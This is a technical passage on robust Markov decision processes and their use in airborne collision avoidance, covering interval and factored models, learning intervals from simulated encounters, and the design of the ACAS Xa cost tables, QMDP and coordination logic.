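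In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) describe their version as a small, simplified instance of a problem from Kochenderfer's 2015 textbook. The ownship's manoeuvre succeeds with probability 0.8. The intruder climbs with probability 0.3, descends with probability 0.3 and stays level with probability 0.4. The learning algorithm does not receive these probabilities and has to estimate them from simulated encounters.

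Two later papers use larger versions of the problem. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) uses a 20 by 24 grid and treats the two aircraft as separate parts of the model. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses grids of up to 200 by 40, with probabilities that change along the grid. Neither description mentions vertical speeds or a delay before the pilot responds, both of which mattered a great deal in the previous section's encounters.

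### Planning against the worst probabilities

A robust MDP replaces each transition distribution with a set of distributions, written $\mathcal{T}(s,a)$, and assumes only that the true one is in the set. If the set is defined by a lower and an upper bound on each probability, the model is an interval MDP. The robust value of a policy is its value under the worst distributions in these sets. For the grid, this is the policy's lowest possible probability of success.

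The best robust policy satisfies a modified Bellman equation. With costs, as in the hand-worked example, it reads

$$V(s) = \min_{a} \max_{T \in \mathcal{T}(s,a)} \Big[\, C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s')\, V(s') \,\Big].$$

The only change is the maximum. For each action, the computer finds the distribution that gives the highest expected cost, then picks the action for which this worst case is lowest. The literature describes the calculation as a game against an opponent called nature, which picks the distribution after the system picks the action.

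When the probabilities are given as intervals, the worst distribution is easy to find. The computer gives every outcome its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the remaining probability in order from the worst outcome to the best, raising each to its upper bound until none remains.

Suppose that in the hand-worked example the noise is −1 with a probability between 0.15 and 0.35, and +1 with a probability in the same range. The noise is zero with the remaining probability, which is between 0.3 and 0.7. At $h = 0$ with one step left, waiting leads to a collision if the noise is zero, so its worst-case expected cost is 0.7. Climbing leads to a collision if the noise is −1, so its worst-case expected cost is 0.36, of which 0.01 is the cost of the alert. With the exact probabilities, the expected costs were 0.5 for waiting and 0.26 for climbing.

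Working backwards as before gives these worst-case costs, with the better action in bold:

| Steps left | $h=0$: wait / alert | $h=1$: wait / alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 / **0.36** | 0.35 / **0.01** |
| 2 | 0.255 / **0.141** | 0.131 / **0.0135** |
| 3 | 0.1028 / **0.0666** | 0.0566 / **0.0165** |
| 4 | 0.0516 / **0.0425** | 0.0325 / **0.0192** |
| 5 | **0.0355** / 0.0359 | 0.0259 / **0.0217** |

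The robust policy alerts earlier. With exact probabilities, the best action at $h = 0$ with four steps left was to wait, because the aircraft might drift apart. Now the total probability of drifting apart may be only 0.3, so waiting is riskier and the system should alert. The policy still waits at $h = 0$ and alerts at $h = 1$ in some cases, but this pattern begins with five steps left.

If the original probabilities are right, alerting at $h = 0$ with four steps left has an expected cost of 0.0275, compared with 0.0256 for waiting. In the worst case the intervals allow, the expected cost is 0.0425 for alerting and 0.0516 for waiting. The robust policy, which alerts here, therefore increases the expected cost by about 0.002 in the first case and reduces it by about 0.009 in the second.

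### Whether a real pilot could be this bad

The one-step calculation used a different worst-case distribution for each action. The worst case for waiting has zero noise with probability 0.7, which leaves 0.15 for each direction. The worst case for climbing has a noise of −1 with probability 0.35. No single distribution has both properties. If the intruder's behaviour made the risk of waiting 0.7, the risk of climbing would be only 0.15.

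With one step left this does no harm, because the system takes only one action and each number is a risk that some intruder could pose for that action. Over several steps, however, the opponent is stronger than an intruder whose probabilities are the same at every altitude. In a two-step encounter that starts at $h = 0$ with no advisories, the opponent first keeps the aircraft at the same altitude with probability 0.7. If they stay there, it does the same again, and if they drift apart, it brings them back together with probability 0.35. The chance of a collision is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.595. An intruder with fixed probabilities can reach at most 0.535, because holding altitude with probability 0.7 leaves only 0.15 for coming back.

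The technical name for this freedom is rectangularity, which means that the set of possible distributions for each state and action is independent of all the others. Researchers accept it mostly because it makes the problem solvable by letting the Bellman equation treat each state separately. Without it, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Schnitzer and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that the extra freedom can only lower the robust value. The guarantee remains true, but it may be much weaker than necessary.

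Whether the opponent is stronger than any real pilot depends on what the pilot can see. A pilot who has not noticed the ownship cannot drift down whenever the ownship is below and up whenever it is above. A pilot who has seen the ownship, or whose own system is issuing advisories, responds to whether the ownship is above or below. Such a pilot will usually try to move away, but if both crews misjudge the situation, they may keep moving towards each other. A model with one fixed set of probabilities would not capture this. Using a different distribution for each action is harder to defend, because the intruder would have to react to an advisory in the same step that the system issues it.

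In the 2022 paper, the algorithm is given a list of the possible transitions and learns only how likely each one is. The intervals, and therefore the worst case, don't cover an intruder that does something not on the list, such as turning.

### Keeping the two aircraft separate

The ownship's manoeuvre and the intruder's movement are two separate random events. A flat model ignores this and lists every joint outcome with its own interval. An example from the 2025 paper shows what is lost. Let the ownship's manoeuvre succeed with a probability $p$ between 0.2 and 0.6, and the intruder's with a probability $q$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying the end points gives an interval for each joint outcome:

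| Manoeuvres that succeed | Probability | Interval | Values if $p=0.6$, $q=0.3$ | An impossible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $pq$ | 0.02–0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Ownship's only | $p(1-q)$ | 0.14–0.54 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Intruder's only | $(1-p)q$ | 0.04–0.24 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Neither | $(1-p)(1-q)$ | 0.28–0.72 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

The numbers in the last column add up to 1 and respect all four intervals, so the flat model allows them. But they are impossible, because $pq$ can equal 0.18 only if $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.3, and then the other three probabilities must be those in the fourth column. In the last column, the intruder's manoeuvre succeeds with probability 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, although $q$ is at most 0.3. If a successful manoeuvre always led to a collision, the flat model would put the worst-case risk at 0.42 instead of 0.3. This kind of error can recur at every step of the encounter.

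A factored model gives each aircraft its own distribution and lets nature choose only $p$ and $q$. Joint probabilities are then products of the two aircraft's probabilities, so the set of joint distributions is curved and a mixture of two allowed distributions may not be allowed. This makes the worst case harder to find, but Schnitzer and colleagues prove that it occurs at a corner, where each aircraft's distribution is at an extreme point of its own set. The example has only four corners. With more outcomes per aircraft, the number of corners can grow exponentially, and the computer has to check them for every state and action each time it updates the values.

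The alternative is to enclose the curved set in a slightly larger one with flat sides, which a linear program can search quickly. The paper uses McCormick envelopes, a technique from the 1970s. Since $p$ is at least 0.2 and $q$ is at least 0.1, the product $(p-0.2)(q-0.1)$ cannot be negative. Multiplying out gives

$$pq \ge 0.1p + 0.2q - 0.02,$$

which is linear in $p$ and $q$ once a new variable stands for $pq$. The other end points give three more inequalities of the same kind. Together they rule out the impossible choice in the table, because a value of 0.18 for $pq$ again forces $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.3$. Any enclosing set gives nature at least as much freedom as it should have, so the computed value is a safe lower bound on the probability of success.

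The encounter used to test the three methods had 11,153 states and about 1.26 million transitions. Each probability could differ from its nominal value by up to 0.025. Checking all the corners gave the exact robust value, 0.73, in 2,536 seconds. Interval arithmetic, the flat method in the table, took 6 seconds but gave only 0.65. The McCormick relaxation gave 0.73 in 44 seconds and matched the exact value to the printed precision at all the other radii tested.

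The radius matters more than the method. The last column below shows roughly how many independent observations would be enough to estimate a single probability to within that radius with 99% confidence, based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error.

| Uncertainty radius | Exact and McCormick value | Interval arithmetic | Observations for one probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26,500 |
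| 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 6,600 |
| 0.025 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 4,200 |
| 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 2,900 |
| 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 265 |

An error of just 0.1 in a probability nearly eliminates the guarantee if the worst-case error can occur at every step. Part of this loss must come from allowing the probabilities to be chosen separately in each state.

Robust values can be used to compare algorithms on the same grid, but values from different grids are not comparable. The difference between 0.65 and 0.73 is the part of the guarantee that interval arithmetic loses. A robust value of 0.73 does not mean that 27% of real encounters between aircraft end in a collision. Every encounter on the grid starts with the aircraft flying towards each other, while real encounters begin in many other ways. The researchers also chose the nominal probabilities to make a test problem, and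 the robust value assumes the worst probabilities near them. The same limits apply to the other success probabilities that these papers report.

### Learning the intervals from simulated encounters

The intervals have been given so far, but in practice they have to come from data. The algorithm in the 2022 paper starts by giving every uncertain probability the interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999, which assumes almost nothing about its value. It then simulates encounters, narrows the intervals and computes a new robust policy. A user can stop it at any time and take the current policy and its worst-case value.

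While exploring, the algorithm follows the policy that would be best if every uncertain probability turned out favourably, so it tries options that might be good. The policy it returns assumes that every uncertain probability turns out badly. Optimistic exploration is harmless in a simulator, but nobody would use it with real aircraft on converging courses. The guarantee therefore applies to the simulated intruder and extends to real ones only as far as the simulator resembles them, which is why designers of real systems use simulators fitted to radar data.

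The update rule treats the old interval as if it came from a small number $n$ of earlier observations. After $N$ new observations, of which $k$ had the outcome in question, the new lower bound is

$$\text{new lower bound} = \frac{n \times \text{old lower bound} + k}{n + N},$$

and the upper bound follows the same formula. Initially $n$ is 10 if the data agree with the old intervals and 5 if they conflict, so conflicting data count for more. Suppose that the intruder climbs in 30 of the first 100 observations, descends in 30 and stays level in 40. The interval for climbing shrinks to between 0.273 and 0.364. If later data contradict an interval, it can move and even widen again, which is useful when behaviour changes over time. The paper demonstrates this on two other test problems, in which the probabilities suddenly change, but not on the aircraft.

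Hoeffding's inequality is a more cautious alternative. For the same 100 observations and an error rate of 1%, it gives an interval from 0.14 to 0.46, which is more than three times as wide but has a stated probability of containing the true value. Suilen and colleagues found that their own rule was the first to reach an optimal policy on all six of their test problems, including the aircraft. Its predictions were usually conservative, but there were exceptions, and the rule has no finite-sample guarantee, which is a serious weakness in a safety argument.

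Guarantees of the second kind are called probably approximately correct, or PAC. In the 2025 paper, the learned intervals all contain the true probabilities with 99.99% confidence. To reach this confidence, the method divides the allowed error of 0.01% among all the probabilities it has to learn. If every interval contains its true probability, the policy's value on the hidden model is at least as good as its robust value.

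Treating the aircraft separately helps a great deal. A flat model needs a separate learned distribution for each combination of the two aircraft's positions. In a factored model, every observation of the intruder at a given position counts towards the same estimate, wherever the ownship is. The factored model also divides the allowed error among fewer probabilities, but this matters less. With Hoeffding's inequality, dividing the error among a million probabilities makes each interval only about 40% wider than dividing it among ten.

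On a 15 by 15 grid, the flat learner could guarantee a success probability of 0.50 after a million simulated encounters. The factored methods reached the same guarantee much sooner:

| Method | Encounters needed | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat intervals | 1,000,000 | 872 |
| Factored, limit on the total error of each distribution | 300,000 | 200 |
| Factored, interval arithmetic | 100,000 | 130 |
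| Factored, McCormick relaxation | 60,000 | 290 |

The method in the second row adapts an older one that limits how far each distribution as a whole may be from its estimate, and it adds the limits for the two aircraft together. The McCormick relaxation needed the least data but took more than twice as long as interval arithmetic, because it solves many linear programs. Interval arithmetic is the quicker way to this guarantee when simulated encounters are very easy to generate, but the McCormick relaxation is better when data are scarce.

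### Probabilities with a common cause

Treating the aircraft separately does not use everything a designer might know. The intruder's chance of climbing may vary from place to place but still depend on the same few unknown quantities, or parameters. The 2026 paper assumes that the designer knows the formulas for this chance but not the values of the parameters.

The paper gives a small example with one parameter. In an aircraft version of it, the intruder climbs with probability $\theta$ in one part of the grid and $1 - \theta$ in another, and the data put both probabilities between 0.4 and 0.7. If the two intervals are treated separately, both probabilities could be 0.7. But the second interval means that $\theta$ is between 0.3 and 0.6, so together the intervals leave only values from 0.4 to 0.6. Data from one part of the grid have therefore narrowed the range in the other. With more parameters,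 each measured interval rules out some combinations of parameter values, and the method keeps the rest.

In the aircraft benchmark, the parameters are weights that mix several patterns of motion. They determine both the intruder's vertical movement and the success of the ownship's manoeuvres, and all the probabilities change linearly along the grid. The paper's tables list six parameters, but the appendix that describes the model names four. The tables also give higher counts than the appendix for two other benchmarks, so they may include auxiliary parameters, but the paper does not explain the difference. The count does not affect the results below, though rebuilding the benchmark would require the published model files.

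The experiment used 100,000 simulated encounters on each grid, with actions chosen at random, to calculate lower and upper bounds on the success probability of the policy that is optimal for the true model. The bounds hold with 99.9% confidence.

| Grid | States | Pooling identical formulas only | Shared parameters, one interval per formula | Shared parameters, full region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
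| 50 × 10 | 5,463 | 0.670–0.814 | 0.719–0.767 | 0.725–0.761 |
| 100 × 20 | 39,028 | 0.745–0.906 | 0.805–0.865 | 0.814–0.858 |
| 200 × 40 | 294,458 | 0.628–0.920 | 0.754–0.850 | 0.769–0.838 |

The third column is the baseline, which combines observations only where two transitions have exactly the same formula. The method in the fourth column uses the region of possible parameter values to tighten the interval for each formula, then solves an ordinary interval MDP. The method in the last column uses the whole region and solves a linear program for each state and action. On the largest grid, the baseline gives bounds 0.292 wide in 688 seconds. The fourth column's method reduces the width to 0.096 in 883 seconds, and the last column's method reduces it to 0.069 in 4,464 seconds.

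Keeping only a separate range for each parameter takes less computation, but it discards how the parameters constrain each other. The bounds on the largest grid then widen to 0.550–0.928, which is worse than the baseline.

Even in the last column, nature can choose different parameter values in each state, because requiring a single choice throughout would make the problem intractable. The method shrinks the set of values nature can choose from, but the modelled intruder can still behave like a different pilot from one state to the next.

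The guarantee also assumes that the formulas are correct. If they are, the probability that no parameter values fit all the measured intervals at once is at most 0.1%, so such a result is evidence against the formulas. Separate intervals would not provide this check. However, wrong formulas may still fit the data, so a fit does not show that the formulas are correct.

### When the system cannot see the intruder exactly

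The grid models above assume that the positions of both aircraft are known. With noisy sensors, the problem becomes a robust POMDP, in which the probabilities of the measurements may also lie in intervals. This is much harder to solve because all states that produce the same observation have to share the same action, so the computer can no longer choose the best action for each state separately. Finding the best policy for a POMDP is undecidable in general, even when every probability is known exactly.

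Suilen, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization*, built an altitude model closer to the textbook encounter than the grid is. Its state consists of the relative altitude, the relative vertical rate, the time to a possible collision (up to 40 seconds) and whether the pilot is responding to advisories. The model has 175,861 states and 1,905 possible observations. The probability that an observation is correct is 0.95 in the basic version, somewhere between 0.90 and 0.95 in a second version, and somewhere between 0.75 and 0.95 in a third.

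The algorithm looks for a policy whose probability of avoiding a collision for 40 seconds meets a required minimum. It starts from a guess, replaces the difficult equations with simpler convex ones that are accurate near that guess, solves them and repeats. After each round, it calculates the current policy's worst-case performance, so any policy that passes this check meets the requirement within the model, even though the convex equations are approximate.

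With a requirement of 0.93, the algorithm succeeded in all three versions. The solver needed 137 seconds with exact probabilities, 637 with the narrow interval and 1,314 with the wide one. At 0.95 the algorithm failed with the wide interval, and at 0.97 it succeeded only with exact probabilities. A suitable policy may still exist in the cases where it failed, because the search can get stuck at a local optimum.

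The policies also have no memory of earlier observations, so they cannot detect when an altitude reading is implausible given the previous one. ACAS X avoids this problem by maintaining a belief over states. The model is also coarse, with 33 altitudes spaced 250 feet apart over 8,000 feet, while an NMAC depends on a difference of 100 feet.

In *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2020) made the optimisation smaller, so that it could handle a model with 476,009 states. The earlier method ran out of memory on this model. The encounter takes place in two dimensions, and the ownship can accelerate in both. The system observes the intruder's position only to within 300 feet, and the pilot is responsive with a probability between 0.70 and 0.90. The aim is to reach the target while staying 400 feet away from the intruder.

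The paper considers three intruders. For each, the system knows only an interval containing the probability that the intruder accelerates in a particular direction. The interval is 0.2 to 0.8 for A1, 0.3 to 0.7 for A2 and 0.4 to 0.6 for A3. The paper gives the success probabilities as 0.997, 0.976 and 0.76 respectively, which would make A1 the easiest to avoid. This order is probably reversed, with 0.997 belonging to A3 and 0.76 to A1. Every behaviour possible for A3 is also possible for A1, so a policy that guarantees 0.997 against A1 guarantees at least 0.997 against A3. The printed order could be right only if the search had settled on a poor policy for A3.

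The paper also tests the policy computed for A3 against A1, where its guarantee was only 0.55. If the order is indeed reversed, planning for the wider interval raises the guarantee against A1 from 0.55 to 0.76. This comparison is the paper's best argument for robust planning, because a designer who is too confident about the intruder ends up with the policy for A3.

Cubuktepe and colleagues can also give a policy a small memory by using a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of internal states and can move between them after each observation. In a spacecraft example in the same paper, a controller with five internal states changed orbit 4 times, while the policy without memory changed orbit 17 times. The paper does not report a similar comparison for the aircraft.

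*Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) obtains the memory from a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier inputs from step to step. The planner finds the worst probabilities for the current controller, trains the network on the POMDP with those probabilities, extracts a new finite-state controller from the network, and repeats. The extraction matters because the worst-case performance of a finite-state controller is much easier to calculate than that of the network itself.

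## ACAS Xa: how safety requirements became a table of costs

The designers of ACAS Xa chose one model of how aircraft and pilots behave and computed the advice with the lowest expected cost under that model. For the most part, they did not plan against worst-case probabilities. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes an early prototype in detail. Later versions kept its structure but changed many of its numbers.

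### The state and the grid

The prototype's vertical logic uses five variables:

| Variable | Meaning | Grid | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | Intruder's altitude relative to the ownship | −1,000 to 1,000 ft, every 100 ft | 21 |
| $\dot h_0$ | Ownship's vertical rate | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min, every 250 ft/min | 21 |
| $\dot h_1$ | Intruder's vertical rate | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min, every 250 ft/min | 21 |
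| $s_{RA}$ | Current advisory and the pilot's response to it | One value for each combination | 23 |
| $\tau$ | Time until horizontal separation is lost | 0 to 40 s, every second | 41 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives about 8.7 million states.

The first advisory is always a climb or a descent at 1,500 feet per minute. The system can then strengthen it to 2,500, reverse it or drop it, whereas the 2010 logic could not change an advisory after issuing it. In the basic version, the pilot starts to respond to a first advisory after exactly five seconds and to any later one after three. The variable $s_{RA}$ therefore needs 23 values: one for no advisory, five for each of the two first advisories as the delay runs down, and three for each of the four later ones. ACAS Xa has the same advisories as TCAS II, including some that only limit a climb or descent, which the prototype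 lacks.

In the model, unless a pilot is following an advisory, each aircraft's vertical acceleration is drawn every second from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. The computer approximates this with five cases: neither aircraft accelerates, with probability 1/3, or one of the two accelerates up or down, with probability 1/6 for each of the four combinations. Each second's acceleration is independent of the last, whereas a real pilot who begins to level off usually continues.

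The resulting state usually falls between grid points, so the computer divides its probability among the nearest ones. For example, it treats an altitude difference of 130 feet as 100 feet with probability 0.7 and 200 feet with probability 0.3. A finer grid would reduce the error but need more memory.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also tried a simple form of robust planning. For each action, the computer used the worst of three models, whose noise had standard deviations of 4, 6 and 8 feet per second squared. In simulated encounters based on radar recordings, this cut NMACs by about two thirds compared with the best logic optimised for a single noise level. The share of encounters with an alert rose from 93% to 96%.

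### Folding the horizontal motion into a countdown

Describing the horizontal geometry requires three more variables: the distance between the aircraft, their relative speed, and the angle between the relative velocity and the direction to the intruder. On the prototype's grid, these have 730,000 combinations. The vertical variables without $\tau$ have 213,000, so a single table covering both sets would have about 155 billion states and take up more than a terabyte.

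In *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos avoid this by solving the vertical and horizontal problems separately. Their method requires that advisories do not affect horizontal motion and that costs depend only on the vertical state and the advisory. The encounter must also end when the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally.

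The computer then makes two tables in advance. One gives the expected cost $Q_k(v,a)$ of advisory $a$ in vertical state $v$ if exactly $k$ seconds remain. The other gives the probability $D_k(u)$ that exactly $k$ seconds remain when the horizontal state is $u$. In flight, the system combines them:

$$Q(v,u,a) = D_{\text{later}}(u)\,Q_{\text{later}}(v,a) + \sum_{k=0}^{39} D_k(u)\,Q_k(v,a).$$

The first term covers the possibility that the aircraft do not come within 500 feet horizontally in the next 39 seconds. The two tables together take up about 500 megabytes, and a single processor core computed both in less than four minutes.

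In one simulated encounter, dividing distance by closing speed gave a single estimate of about 22 seconds until the aircraft came close. The table instead gave a 40% chance that they would not come close horizontally within the planning period, and an average time of 12 seconds if they did. The resulting expected costs were 0.0093 for a descent, 0.0097 for no advisory and 0.0113 for a climb, so the system advised a descent. The intruder then began to descend faster, and three seconds later the system reversed its advice. The aircraft passed 595 feet apart vertically, compared with 44 feet with TCAS.

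The 2011 report compares the full distribution with the single estimate in realistic encounters with noisy sensors. Using the distribution cut the alert rate from 39% to 20%, because the system could recognise many intruders that would pass safely to one side. But it also raised the NMAC rate from 34 to 70 per million encounters.

The combined cost is only an approximation, because each $Q_k$ is computed as if the system knew exactly how much time remains and would use that in all its later decisions. In flight, the remaining time stays uncertain, so the later decisions are harder than they are in the calculation. The rule that the encounter ends at 500 feet also doesn't work for aircraft on nearly parallel paths, which can stay within 500 feet of each other for many seconds. The designers therefore added five more decision steps at $\tau = 0$.

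### Pilots who respond late or not at all

A fixed pilot response delay of five seconds is convenient but unrealistic. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer) replaces it with a random delay. In each second after a first advisory, a pilot who has not yet responded does so with probability 1/6. The average delay is still five seconds, but one pilot in six responds at once, and 16% take ten seconds or longer. For later advisories the probability is 1/4, and the average delay is three seconds.

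Because the chance of a response is the same every second, the model only has to record the current advisory and what the pilot is doing, without a countdown. The system cannot observe the pilot's response directly, so it infers the response from the vertical rate. If the ownship stays level after a descend advisory, the system lowers its estimate of the probability that the pilot is complying.

The paper has two versions of this model, which differ in what the pilot does before responding to a new advisory. In the first, the pilot follows no advisory. In the second, the pilot may keep following the old one, which makes a reversal more urgent because the pilot may continue in the wrong direction for several seconds.

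The researchers optimised one logic for each version and another for the fixed delay. They then tested all three, and TCAS, with each kind of pilot in 500,000 simulated encounters. The table gives NMACs per 100,000 encounters.

| Pilot in the simulation | Logic for random delay, old advisory dropped | Logic for random delay, old advisory kept | Logic for fixed delay | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
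| Random delay, old advisory dropped | 7.2 | 7.9 | 14.0 | 26.9 |
| Random delay, old advisory kept | 6.5 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 20.6 |
| Fixed delay | 5.9 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 11.3 |

The logic for a fixed delay does well when pilots behave as it assumes, but its NMAC rate more than doubles in the first row. The rates for the other two optimised logics vary much less. These two alert in about 13% of encounters, compared with 11.5% for the fixed-delay logic and 47.5% for TCAS. The small difference between the two random-delay logics may be due to sampling error.

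In the random-delay simulations, some pilots never respond before the aircraft pass each other. No simulated pilot responds too weakly or deliberately manoeuvres against the advisory.

### The requirements as costs

Each operational requirement enters the Markov decision process as the cost of an event. The three prototypes described so far used these weights:

| Event | Requirement | Head-on prototype | Three-dimensional prototype | Random-delay prototype |
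|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC | Prevent collisions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Issuing an advisory | Avoid needless alerts | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Strengthening | Avoid demanding more after the first advisory | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Reversing | Avoid contradicting earlier advice | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Each second without an advisory | Withdraw advice after the danger | −0.0001 | −0.0001 | −0.000001 |
| Crossing altitudes | Avoid sending a pilot towards the intruder | None | None | None |

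Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose the weights for the head-on prototype "somewhat arbitrarily". They gave strengthening a slightly lower cost than reversing because strengthening requires a less severe manoeuvre. If the other costs stay the same, lowering the alert cost from 0.01 to 0.001 means an advisory needs to reduce the NMAC probability by only a tenth as much to be worth issuing.

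The negative cost in the fifth row is a small reward for staying silent, intended to control when an advisory ends. In the three-dimensional prototype, the reward lost over ten seconds of alerting equals the cost of the alert itself. The reward also affected safety and the number of advisory changes. In the 2011 report's simulations with two intruders and perfect sensors, removing it cut NMACs from 114 to 85 per 100,000 encounters and the share of encounters with a strengthened advisory from 14% to 5%, but raised the average time under an advisory from 11.4 to 14.9 seconds.

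An altitude-crossing advisory takes the ownship through the intruder's altitude before they pass. This can be the safest choice if, for example, the ownship is just below the intruder and already climbing too fast to stop in time. But pilots are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them, and a crossing may contradict the controller's instructions. Without a separate cost, the optimisation does not account for this reluctance. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that later versions of ACAS Xa discouraged crossings except when the aircraft were closing quickly in altitude, but they do not publish the weights.

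### Costs added in flight

Some requirements depend on information that the state leaves out. For example, descending can be dangerous near the ground, but none of the five state variables records the ownship's height above the ground. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos suggest adding this height as a variable, with a large penalty for descending at low height. Dividing the height into ten bands would make the vertical table ten times as large.

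ACAS Xa instead uses online costs, which the onboard computer adds to the values from the table just before it chooses an advisory. Near the ground, it can add such a high cost to descending that it always chooses another action. It can do the same for climbing when another aircraft has sent the message "do not climb".

This saves memory, but the values in the table are still computed as if every advisory will be available later. The earlier hand-worked example shows why this matters. With four steps left and both aircraft at the same altitude, the best action was to wait, because the ownship could later go either up or down.

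Now suppose that descending is forbidden throughout. A system that uses the old table and merely rules out descents will still wait, and its true expected cost is 0.0547. If the model includes the ban, the best policy is to climb at once, with an expected cost of 0.0275. The online cost prevents the forbidden manoeuvre but does not make the system prepare for the ban. Designers can look for such cases in simulation and adjust the online costs, but the system's final choices are no longer optimal for the original model.

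### Choosing an advisory from noisy measurements

Every second, the tracker updates the belief, which in practice is a list of sample states with their probabilities. The system averages the cost of each advisory over this list:

$$\pi(b) = \arg\min_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a).$$

Researchers call this rule QMDP because it uses the $Q$ values of an MDP whose state is fully known. When a state falls between grid points, the system interpolates between the costs at those points. It could not interpolate between advisories, since there is no useful average of "climb" and "descend". A decision takes less than a millisecond.

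Averaging costs over the possible states is safer than acting on the most likely state alone. Suppose one step remains in the hand-worked example. The ownship is two units above the intruder with probability 0.6 and one unit above with probability 0.4. In the more likely state, there is no reason to alert. But the average cost is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 for waiting and 0.01 for climbing, so QMDP selects a climb.

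The known weakness of QMDP is that it assumes all uncertainty about the state will disappear after the next step. Suppose that two steps remain and the ownship is equally likely to be one unit above or one unit below the intruder. QMDP estimates a cost of 0.070 for waiting and 0.079 for climbing, so it chooses to wait. But if no new altitude measurement arrives, the true expected cost is 0.229 for waiting and 0.145 for climbing immediately.

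This case is extreme because real systems receive measurements every second. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expect QMDP to work well because the choice of advisory has little effect on how accurately the system can track the intruder. QMDP does badly in problems where some actions are worth taking mainly for the information they provide, which is not true of collision avoidance. But persistent uncertainty can still cause trouble. Katz and colleagues note that errors in an intruder's measured bearing are correlated over time, so waiting a second may not correct them. The prototype's sensor model left out such persistent biases.

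### Coordinating with another aircraft

The 2011 report compares two methods for encounters in which both aircraft carry the system. The first, which seems the more natural choice, is to compute one joint policy for both aircraft. In the second, simpler method, each aircraft uses a table computed on the assumption that the other will not try to avoid it. The results come from 500,000 simulated encounters based on radar recordings. The alert rates are for one of the two aircraft, with noisy sensors.

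| Method | NMACs per million, perfect sensors | NMACs per million, noisy sensors | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint policy, no messages | 7.7 | 165 | 30% |
| Separate policies, no messages | 7.0 | 30 | 41% |
| Joint policy, one aircraft decides for both | Not tested | 15 | 31% |
| Separate policies with compatible advisories | 2.7 | 6.8 | 41% |
| TCAS | 12 | 14 | 51% |

The joint policy can alert later because it assumes that both aircraft will move apart. With noisy sensors, however, each aircraft may estimate that it is the higher one, and both then climb. Without messages to prevent this, the joint policy was by far the most dangerous method in the table, even though it is optimal when both aircraft have exact state information.

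The method in the fourth row keeps the address rule from TCAS, and the aircraft that has to change direction picks the lowest-cost compatible advisory. This method had the fewest NMACs, although such low rates are hard to estimate precisely from half a million encounters. It also works with existing TCAS messages, which can forbid a direction but cannot specify an exact advisory. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) says that the airliner version of ACAS X will use the TCAS mechanism because the two systems will operate in the same airspace for many years.

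### Several intruders at once

On the prototype's grid, each additional intruder's altitude and vertical rate would make the table 441 times as large. The system instead looks up the costs for each intruder separately and then combines them. Avoiding only the closest intruder would be simpler, but it could send the ownship towards another one.

One way to combine the costs is a max-min rule. For each advisory, the system takes the highest expected cost over all the intruders, then chooses the advisory for which this highest cost is lowest:

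$$a^* = \arg\min_a \max_i Q_i(a).$$

The 2011 report gives these expected costs at one moment in a simulated encounter:

| | Descend | Climb | No advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First intruder | 0.00595 | 0.00741 | 0.00601 |
| Second intruder | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0 |
| Maximum | **0.00595** | 0.00741 | 0.00601 |
| Sum | 0.00695 | 0.00841 | **0.00601** |

The max-min rule advises a descent. Adding the costs would delay the alert, because the sum counts the alert cost of 0.001 twice. In simulations with perfect sensors and no reward for not alerting, the max-min rule led to 85 NMACs per 100,000 encounters, compared with 106 for the sum and 294 for TCAS.

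But taking the maximum does not add the risks together, so two intruders that each pose a 1% risk count no more than one. The report suggests a compromise that adds the collision costs but counts the alert cost only once, though it gives no simulation results for it. All these methods also compute the costs for each intruder as if later moves will be chosen with only that intruder in mind. The system may therefore delay a climb that a second aircraft will soon block, or take the ownship between two intruders.

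### The first comparisons with TCAS

The early prototypes beat TCAS by a wide margin, but the size of the margin depended heavily on the encounters.

| Simulated encounters | Prototype: NMACs per million | TCAS: NMACs per million | Prototype: alert rate | TCAS: alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, random vertical accelerations, perfect sensors | 3 | 169 | 69% | 99% |
| Three-dimensional, random accelerations, perfect sensors | 2 | 101 | 54% | 99% |
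| Based on radar recordings, noisy sensors | 70 | 143 | 20% | 50% |

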